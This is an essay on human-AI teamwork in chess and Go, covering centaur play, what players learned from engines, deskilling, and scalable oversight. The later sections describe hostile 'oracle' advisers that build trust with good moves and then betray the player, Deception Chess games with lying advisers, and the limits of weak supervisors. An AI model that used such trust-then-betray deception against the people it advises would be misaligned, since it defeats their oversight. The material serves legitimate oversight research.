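Winning a tournament can reflect better hardware or a lucky pairing, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, looked at the moves themselves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) compared 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments with 849 by unassisted engines from the same years, each covering at least 100 moves. Regan graded them with Stockfish 4, which came out five years after the last of these tournaments. An earlier version of his study used Rybka 3, which might have favoured the many teams that relied on Rybka.

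When Regan ranked the performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice, centaurs took eight of the top ten places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. But when he ranked them by average error, or how much each move worsened Stockfish's evaluation of the position, centaurs took slightly less than half of the top places. Adjusting the errors for how lopsided the position was didn't change this.

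Average error is probably the better guide to quality, because a team that consults several engines and plays the move most of them favour will tend to agree with yet another engine, whether or not that move is best. But the comparison on error was somewhat unfair to the centaurs. The best engine-only performances came from CEGT's matches, which allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while Freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes at the start, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. The human players may therefore have added something, but not enough to show up clearly in the study as fewer or smaller errors.

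### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein isolated one part of the person's job, deciding which partner to trust, by building centaurs entirely out of programs. Maia, trained only on human games, took the place of a strong amateur rated 1,900. Its partner was Leela, trained by playing against itself. Neither searched ahead. When they suggested different moves, a third program chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish.

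In the first experiment the researchers used a version of Leela slightly weaker than Maia, so neither partner was superhuman. The scores were:

| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| A strong engine, looking one move ahead | 48% |
| The same engine at its best search depth | 50% |
| A selector trained on the team's own games | 54% |
| A selector that could foresee the opponent's replies | 80% |

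Searching 15 moves deep, the strong engine would have scored 94% if it had played the games itself, but as a selector it barely improved the team more than a shallow search did. The researchers attribute this to a "curse of knowledge". A strong engine evaluates a move as if it will also play the rest of the game, so it may choose one that needs a precise follow-up neither Maia nor Leela will find.

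The trained selector did better, although it saw only the position and not the suggested moves. During training, the researchers had the team play on from each disagreement twice, once with Maia's move and once with Leela's. The selector learned from the results which partner's move to choose in which kind of position. It also learned a little chess, such as giving more weight to pieces under attack, but no simple rule explained its choices.

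The researchers then kept Maia the same and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela, strengthening Stockfish to match. The trained selector and the strong engine each still made the team better than Leela alone when the gap in strength was smallest, but neither did at the two larger gaps. The selector with foresight still produced large gains, though it rarely chose Maia's moves.

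That last result suggests that a much weaker partner can still contribute something valuable in a few important positions. But it exaggerates how much of the gain came from Maia's judgement, because the selector could simulate both moves against the actual opponent and see which game turned out better. Even a mediocre move will sometimes lead to a position that this opponent happens to misplay. Nobody has that information in a real game, and the selectors without it stopped finding Maia's good moves just as the gap in strength became large.

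### What is left for correspondence players

Correspondence chess is the closest thing to a centaur contest that still exists. The games can take months, and the international federation, the ICCF, allows engines. Jon Edwards won its 32nd world championship with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards reports that strong events now regularly finish with every game drawn.

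Before neural-network engines, Edwards could still win by doing better research than his opponents. In one game he reached a position from a 2014 opening book, where the engines' top choice was a line that won a pawn. He saw that this line led to a drawn endgame and found a rook move that led to a winning one instead. That endgame was too far ahead for the engines of the time to calculate.

Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov in the world championship final shows how much harder this has become. He had a four-step plan to lure a black pawn forward and then attack on the other side of the board. The pawn took until move 71 to advance two squares. He believed he could force it further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

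So many draws don't prove that the person contributes nothing. If a good engine can defend nearly any reasonable position, a player who slightly improves on the engine's moves will still draw. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argues that players and engines do their opening research together, and that the engine doesn't do all the work. A match between correspondence players and an unattended engine with the same hardware and time would be more informative. But a 50% score would be just as ambiguous, unless the starting positions were unbalanced enough to produce some wins.

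Choosing between engines is still useful because they have different blind spots, as Lc0's fortress against Stockfish in 2025 showed. But programs can now do the choosing. In the Marginal Revolution post *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, the economist Tyler Cowen describes how Tom Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy. When one approach got stuck, the system turned to another. It played better than AlphaZero alone and handled puzzles by the mathematician Roger Penrose that are difficult for ordinary engines.

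Cowen had earlier been one of the best-known optimists about centaurs, and his book *Average Is Over* presented these teams of people and machines as a model for the future of work. The essayist Gwern Branwen called this irresponsible in comments reproduced on the forum LessWrong (avturchin, 2018, *Gwern about centaurs*). He argued that engines would obviously keep improving until the person became a "net liability", and estimated that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go.

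A reader objected that we can't generalise from games with complete information and limited options to everything people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from those games when they liked the conclusion. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection.

Gwern was right that centaurs lost their advantage, but his dates are guesses, because the large freestyle tournaments stopped in 2008 and nobody measured when it happened. He also claimed more than the chess evidence shows. A person who adds nothing to the engine can still avoid doing harm by playing its recommended moves, and becomes a liability by overruling it too often.

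### Teams outside chess

Experiments in other fields show that people often overrule an AI when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code.

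Hedges' g puts results from different tasks on one scale. It is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. Teams did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, but worse than whichever partner was better alone, with a g of −0.23. On average, it would have been better to use only the stronger partner.

The average hides a large difference. When the person was the better partner, teams beat both partners, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, teams fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, found both patterns with the same design:

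| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. In the hotel review task, guessing would be right 50% of the time if half the reviews were fake, and people had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. Shoresh and Loewenstein's selectors had a similar problem with a much weaker partner.

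The type of task also mattered. Teams had the clearest losses when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). For creating text, images and the like, the estimate was 0.19, but only 34 comparisons involved creation, too few to rule out no gain. Neither explanations from the AI nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference.

These experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice. Only ten studies included feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Cramton and Stephen, by contrast, had long experience with their engines' mistakes before they won the freestyle tournament.

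The estimated g was 0.30 when participants received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, against −0.31 for explanations without feedback. But the positive figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result. Berger and colleagues also found, in three studies with data for each trial, that people learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals to learn from. If people learn only to follow the AI, the loss will shrink towards zero, but the team won't become better than the AI alone.

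Newer AI systems haven't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all absent from the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without eight unusual experiments). AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures need independent confirmation. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so we can't tell from most of this research whether the person added anything.

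Vaccaro and colleagues did find better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Their earlier analysis had only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. The newer evidence is stronger but still exploratory, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Dividing the work should help if the person is better at some part of it and the team knows which part. In chess, engines now do most of what Cramton and Stephen did in 2005.

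## What have human players learned from the machines that beat them, and what have they lost?

People may still learn from an engine even if they can add nothing to its play. How much they can learn depends on where its strength comes from. A player can't copy a search through millions of positions, but could learn a general idea about which positions are good and use it without a computer.

AlphaZero is a good place to look for such ideas because it learned chess without studying human games. Much of what it learned was still familiar. It settled on openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can follow most of its moves after playing through a few variations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) also found human chess concepts in its neural network. They tested whether they could identify each concept from the network's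 internal numbers, and traced when and where it appeared. Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, analysed AlphaZero's openings.

This method can only find concepts that people already have, since someone has to name a concept before testing for it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people did not have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

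When AlphaZero searches a position, it ends up with one line of play it prefers and others it has considered and rejected. For every position along each line, its network also produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on these activations. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They looked for weights v such that, at every step:

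v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

Here z stands for the activations. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many sets of weights can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

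The researchers tested whether each of the resulting candidates could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than patterns from grandmaster games did. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than two in every 100 original candidates. Passing the second filter is only indirect evidence that an idea is new to people, because a grandmaster may know an idea but seldom get the chance to use it.

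One of the surviving ideas appears in a puzzle where the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sends the bishop further up the board to provoke a pawn move, then brings it back to the square the grandmaster chose. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better, because the pawn move has weakened Black's king just enough; without it, White would be losing.

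The researchers found such ideas hard to put into words, so they taught them by example. Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
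|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the likely size of the error due to chance) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the results imply one of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain is still more than twice that, so it probably wasn't just luck.

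It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned. The researchers compared the early version of AlphaZero they trained with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved much less. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters. The researchers acknowledge that seeing a dozen surprising solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves, although they think players this experienced are less susceptible. The later puzzles may also have been easier. Nobody tested whether the grandmasters still remembered the ideas months later or won more games with them.

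### Go after AlphaGo

Professional games provide much larger samples, but not under controlled conditions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs followed within about a year. Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to grade 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They found that the quality of play had barely changed for 66 years before it rose sharply after 2016.

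They also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. After AlphaGo, players tended to make this novel move earlier. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterward, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the difference shrank to 0.09.

The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes an earlier study that provides better evidence. In that study, professionals serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. But the soldiers probably also had less time to practise, which could explain part of the difference.

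### Understanding or memory?

Players do not seem to have improved only by memorising the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40% of professional moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from the AI's preferred moves, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

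These results make it unlikely that players were just reciting whole openings, but they could still have memorised parts of them. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners, and a new board position can contain four familiar corners. A player might also remember a program's second choice, which would count as differing from the AI's move. The study also covered only the first 60 moves of each game. Korean professional games last 216 moves on average, according to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020).

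Go players also seem to copy the machines. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program much more often since 2017, when such a program became public. It suggests that people copy the program's solutions and then pass them on. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals train every day by replicating moves the AI suggests. In the TalkChess thread *Article*, towforce (2026) quotes an *MIT Technology Review* report that even top professionals don't understand all of the AI's moves.

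Some of the change goes beyond copying individual moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "tension", which is how much the fate of each group of stones depends on what happens elsewhere on the board. Professional games since 2016 have had more tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and nearly as much as games played by the engine Leela Zero. Simple habits, such as how far players move from the previous stone, don't seem to explain the increase.

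Professionals still play these complicated positions worse than engines do. In games that remain balanced, engines' error rates seem to stay low, but human error rates rise steadily through the late middlegame, by which point copied openings would be little help.

AI may not have caused the whole change, because tension began rising around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues link this to early programs such as Crazy Stone. But Bilalić and colleagues put Crazy Stone at only about 2,000 Elo, when the best human player was close to 4,000, so professionals can't have learned much from it. Something else was probably changing the professional game, and it may also have contributed to the rise after AlphaGo.

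### Slower gains in chess

Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to grade 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 players over 65. The top players improved gradually from the mid-1990s. The share of their moves that matched Stockfish's choice rose by only about two percentage points between 1995 and 2010. Juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading.

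The neural-network engines of the late 2010s made no visible difference to how well the top players played. Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" in 2019 and said it had made him a very different player. He went 125 games unbeaten between July 2018 and October 2020. Yet his moves in 2018 and 2019, though among his best, were slightly worse than those he played in the early 2010s.

Chess players may have had less left to learn. They had been studying with superhuman engines for more than a decade by the time AlphaZero appeared, whereas Go players had nothing comparable before AlphaGo. The studies also covered different parts of the game. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves, where memorised engine analysis is most useful, while Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves. Top players also set each other harder problems as they improve, so their accuracy may stay flat.

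On any of these readings, the human gain is small compared with the gap between humans and engines. On the yearly lists used in the chess study, the highest human rating rose 152 points, from 2,720 in 1985 to 2,872 in 2013. The best engine available to players gained 160 points in four years, from 2,712 in 2002 to 2,872 in 2006. Bilalić and colleagues put Stockfish 16 at over 3,550, about 700 points above the top human rating in 2013.

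The gap in Go may be even larger. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would score on average about one point in 1,600 games against it, though as in chess, this is only a rough figure.

### Losing skill by relying on a machine

Chess and Go players study with engines but have to compete without them, so anyone who let their own judgement decline would soon start losing. Many other people use AI during the work itself. A doctor performing a colonoscopy, for example, can use software that marks possible growths on the video from inside the bowel. This may help the doctor find more growths, but it could also make the doctor less careful or less skilled when the software is off.

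Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four Polish centres and published their results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared only examinations performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. This was a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

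The result is worrying, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and detection may vary with the season or have been falling anyway.

A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp measuring 5 millimetres or more:

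| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found almost no change from the first phase. Patients in the last phase were older, for example, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also performed only 14 to 25 examinations each after giving up the software.

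The Norwegian study doesn't refute the Polish one, although it was planned in advance and had more examinations. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from it, so they may never have relied on it much. Their results are uncertain enough to be compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

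Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI. A trial that did, and tested both groups without it, could separate the effect of the software from ordinary changes over time. It would need to test the doctors during the months of AI use and again afterward, because the two existing studies measured different things.

### Lee Sedol and the players who stayed

Some players lost the prospect of being the best, which accuracy scores don't measure. Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, after 25 years as a professional Go player. He had won one of his five games against AlphaGo, and thought a bug in the program had probably helped him. He told the Yonhap news agency that even as the world's number one he would not be at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019).

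He has since given other reasons. In Google's *8 years later*, he recalled being amazed by how brilliantly AlphaGo played. But The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports that he also compared the match to hitting a tennis ball against a wall, and learning Go from AI to looking at the answer sheet. The same newspaper's *Lee Sedol* reports that in July 2024 he said he had retired because he could no longer enjoy the game, and that people's "awe for creativity, originality, and innovation" had faded since AI appeared. In the *MIT Technology Review* report that towforce quoted, he said he had "learned Go as an art", and that copying moves from an answer key was no longer art.

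The increase in novel moves doesn't really answer this complaint. Shin and colleagues counted a move as novel if it led to a sequence missing from their records of professional games, so a move the player had learned from a program could still count. Novelty also increased among moves that differed from KataGo's choice, which suggests that players did some exploring of their own, but the records can't show where a player found a move.

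Other reactions were less final. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. He said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Lee once said AlphaGo had made him realise he needed to study Go more.

People also stayed interested in the games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* argues that AlphaGo's victory made Go better known and that AI gave players high-quality study tools. Its database contains 31,559 recorded games by 1,852 human players from 2016 to 2024, but it does not count everyone who plays.

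Chess has grown on a much larger scale. The playing site Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had reached 100 million members, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and the 2020 television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many new players. But engines that no person could beat evidently didn't put them off. Nearly all of them were already far weaker than the best human players, so they lost little when a machine became the best, unlike Lee, who had spent his career trying to be the best.

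## Can a weaker player tell a strong engine's good advice from bad?

An amateur can ask an engine about nearly any position and get a better answer than a grandmaster would give. The amateur can reasonably trust that answer, because programmers built the engine to find good moves and it has a long record of winning. A superhuman system whose aims nobody is sure of would be harder to trust. People would need to check its advice even though they couldn't come up with anything better themselves.

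Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that such methods typically exploit some special feature of the problem, such as answers being easier to judge than to produce. In chess, anyone who knows the rules can see who won a game, but Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people can't determine whether a superhuman engine's individual moves were right.

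Judging chess positions can't be much easier than playing well. A player who could reliably judge any position could also find very strong moves, by considering each of the thirty or so legal moves and picking the one that leads to the best position. Since nobody plays nearly as well as Stockfish, nobody can judge positions that well either. But if an adviser suggests two or three moves, the player only has to compare those, which is much easier.

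### An adviser who may want you to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which a player faces an opponent of about the same strength and gets advice from an "oracle", a program much stronger than either of them. A random draw decides whether the oracle is friendly, trained to help the player win, or hostile, trained to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not the result. Hostile oracles are common enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it.

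To test whether players use the advice, the researchers could have them choose a move before hearing it, then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle recommended. The researchers could also make friendly oracles rarer to find the point where players start ignoring the advice. If players ignored it once the chance of a friendly oracle fell below 40%, that would be worse for oversight than if they ignored it only below 20%. All the players would be programs at first, because the training would take millions of games, but people could take the advised player's place later.

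A hostile oracle would need to recommend moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later, so it would have to know what looks good to a person as well as how to play chess. A friendly oracle would also have difficulties, because the best move can look very odd to a person, and a hostile oracle can copy anything the friendly one says to defend its advice. The friendly oracle might therefore have to recommend moves that both are strong and look strong to the player.

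Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to show when good advice is a reason to trust the adviser. In a version with example prizes, one door hides £10, another £2, and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors, and an oracle that may be friendly or hostile recommends a door each time. A friendly oracle recommends the £10 door first, but a hostile one never would, because it would be giving away £10 for the chance to keep the player from winning £2. A player who finds £10 behind the first recommended door can therefore trust the second recommendation. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium because the two types of oracle behave differently enough for the player to tell them apart.

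Now suppose that another door carries a £100 penalty, but only if the player opens it second. A hostile oracle would give away £10 to earn the player's trust, then send the player to that door. In this pooling equilibrium, hostile and friendly oracles make the same first recommendation, so the player learns nothing from good first advice about whether the oracle is friendly.

Chess resembles the game with the penalty, because one bad move can lose a game after thirty good ones. But a hostile oracle takes a risk by waiting to give bad advice, because its good moves may put the player in a position strong enough to win without more help.

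### Two games of Deception Chess

Miller and colleagues didn't run their experiment, but in 2023 a few amateurs tried something similar with human advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which the player, Alex, had a strength of roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's rating scale. The strongest of his three advisers was at about 1,500 or 1,600. One adviser, the organiser, was honest, and the other two were trying to make Alex lose. They discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

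Alex beat a version of the engine Komodo on Chess.com. The site rated it 1,600, but the organiser thought 1,200 to 1,300 was more realistic. By the Elo formula, a player rated 850 has an expected score of 9% against an opponent rated 1,250.

He compared the moves the advisers suggested and asked which would leave him in the best position, rather than testing which advisers were honest. He treated agreement between all three as a strong sign that a move was good, and avoided anything that looked risky. He often recognised a suggestion as good even though he wouldn't have thought of it, and found judging moves much easier than finding them. But after the game, he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers, who used the name aphyer, was the honest one.

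Aphyer had planned to give almost entirely good advice until Alex trusted him, and then betray him, but the computer gave away pawns and collapsed before he had much chance to. His cleverest deception, on move 21, ended up helping Alex. The honest adviser had recommended an active queen move. Aphyer also thought it was best, so he talked Alex out of it by making up a danger that the queen would get trapped. An engine later showed that the danger was real and that the move might have lost the game.

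The honest adviser also had the friendly oracle's problem. On move 30 he suggested a pawn advance that he thought would win easily, but Alex rejected it because it looked like a suspicious sacrifice. The adviser wondered afterwards whether he should have avoided suggesting suspicious-looking moves, even when he believed they were right.

In the second game, the player, Max, was new to chess and sometimes confused by the notation. He again had one honest and two dishonest advisers, all rated about 1,900 on Chess.com, and his opponent was a weaker version of Komodo with an official rating of 1,400. On move 22 a dishonest adviser urged him to capture a rook, while the honest one insisted it was a horrible blunder. Max was running out of time and took the rook immediately. He lost his queen on the next move and was eventually checkmated.

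Afterwards Max said he was sure the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying. He was right, but he may only have become sure after seeing the damage the capture did. He still lost, whereas Alex won despite misjudging his advisers. The wider gap in skill also made honest advice harder to justify. Max couldn't follow variations more than a move or two deep, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, which a dishonest adviser can do as convincingly as an honest one.

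Whether Max's confusion spoiled the test is debatable. People overseeing an advanced AI system would also be short of time and unsure of the details, so an experiment should probably include some time pressure and confusion. But a beginner who mixes up the notation could lose even with three honest advisers, in which case the loss would be weak evidence about deception.

The organiser held only these two games, which are far too few to show how well people handle this kind of advice. Distinguishing a true score of 60% from 50% with reasonable confidence would take about 100 games. The players would also need to play some games without advice and some with only honest advisers, for comparison.

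More games between amateurs would still leave out the most important feature of a superhuman adviser, its ability to tell which moves lose. The rating gap between Alex and his strongest advisers was perhaps 700 points, not far below the gap between Carlsen and a top engine. But a player rated 1,550 often doesn't know which move loses, as aphyer discovered, while a hostile engine would almost always know.

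### Catching an engine in a contradiction

A weaker player who can't tell whether an engine's evaluation is right may still notice when two of its evaluations contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues used this idea to design tests that an amateur can understand.

One test uses forced moves, where a player has only one legal move, for example when the king is in check and the only escape is to a single square. Playing that move can't change who should win, so the engine should give the same evaluation before and after it, measured from the same side.

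The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero and expressed its evaluations on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), with 0 for a draw. Suppose it rates White's position at 0.6 before a forced move and 0.1 after it. A forced move doesn't change the position's true value, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong by 0.25 or more, even if an amateur can't tell which is closer to the truth.

The other tests work similarly. Swapping the two sides' positions shouldn't change the evaluation for the player to move. Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change it either, if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Playing the engine's recommended move shouldn't change it much, because the evaluation already assumes that both sides will play their best moves.

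Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns for the rotation test and took 400,000 positions from a database of games for each of the others. They let the engine search 400 positions for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often its evaluations differed by more than a given amount:

| Test | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
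|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but they still appeared in 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. An amateur might never have questioned the recommendation, but could see that the two estimates contradicted each other and look for the reason.

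More search made the engine more consistent. When Fluri and colleagues let it search eight times as many positions, failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the test and the size of the difference. Each doubling of the search therefore removed between 31% and 47% of the failures. If this continued, reducing them a hundredfold would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

Random sampling also misses many of the worst failures. The researchers tried a program that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions larger. The attack on KataGo similarly came from a search for its weaknesses. When the engine searched 1,600 positions, the program found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. The researchers also found contradictions in Stockfish, although its evaluations aren't directly comparable with Leela's.

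Passing the tests doesn't prove that an engine's evaluations are correct. A program that rated every position as a draw would pass all four without any knowledge of chess. An engine that misjudges a blocked position will probably misjudge its mirror image in the same way. And a system trained to give bad advice could still give consistent evaluations.

Removing one kind of contradiction does not necessarily remove others either. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to forecast future events. They checked whether its probabilities for an event happening and not happening added up to 100%. For 10.9% of the questions, the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. When they instructed GPT-4 to consider both versions of a question together, this fell to 2.9%. But the share of questions where rewording alone changed its answer by more than 20 points rose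 from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### Can a strong student learn from a weak teacher?

A supervisor may not need to recognise every good move. A strong system may already contain the knowledge to find them, so flawed examples might be enough to show it what the supervisor wants. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by using small language models in place of human supervisors.

They trained a small model on chess puzzles from Lichess with the correct answers, so that it became a weak teacher. The teacher then gave its own answers to new puzzles, many of them wrong, and the researchers trained a larger model, the student, on those answers. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

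performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is the share of test puzzles the model solves, and the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. A student that only matches its teacher recovers 0% of the gap. If the teacher solves 30%, the student 46% and the copy 70%, the student has recovered 16 of the 40 points, or 40%.

In chess, students sometimes recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their teachers. With the smallest teachers they recovered almost nothing, and with any given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. This is discouraging for oversight, because a superhuman system may be far more capable than the people overseeing it. However, Burns and colleagues found that larger students recovered more in a set of language tasks.

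Training in smaller steps improved the chess results. The weak teacher trained a slightly larger model, that model trained a larger one, and that one trained the final, largest student. The final student's accuracy then kept rising with its size, whereas it had levelled off when the weak teacher trained the largest models directly.

A student can outdo its teacher if it learns the task without learning all the teacher's mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on records of chess games could sometimes outplay every player in those records when it mostly chose the moves to which it gave the highest probability. If players make different mistakes, one player's blunder is rarely the most likely move. Choosing the most likely move helps less when a single teacher keeps making the same mistake, because the student can learn the mistake as easily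 as the right answer.

Later work shows that the 2023 chess pattern isn't universal. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, repeated the puzzle experiment with two families of openly available models. They report success differently, but we can apply the 2023 measure to their figures. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model:

| Teacher and its score | Student's size | Trained on teacher's answers | Trained on correct answers | Gap recovered |
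|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 (1), 28.5% | 1 | 34.7% | 37.7% | 67% |
| | 7 | 37.0% | 52.9% | 35% |
| | 13 | 38.3% | 54.5% | 38% |
| Qwen3 (0.6), 6.9% | 0.6 | 10.6% | 14.9% | 46% |
| | 1.7 | 22.1% | 23.0% | 94% |
| | 4 | 27.0% | 36.3% | 68% |
| | 8 | 33.7% | 37.0% | 89% |
| | 14 | 38.1% | 39.9% | 95% |

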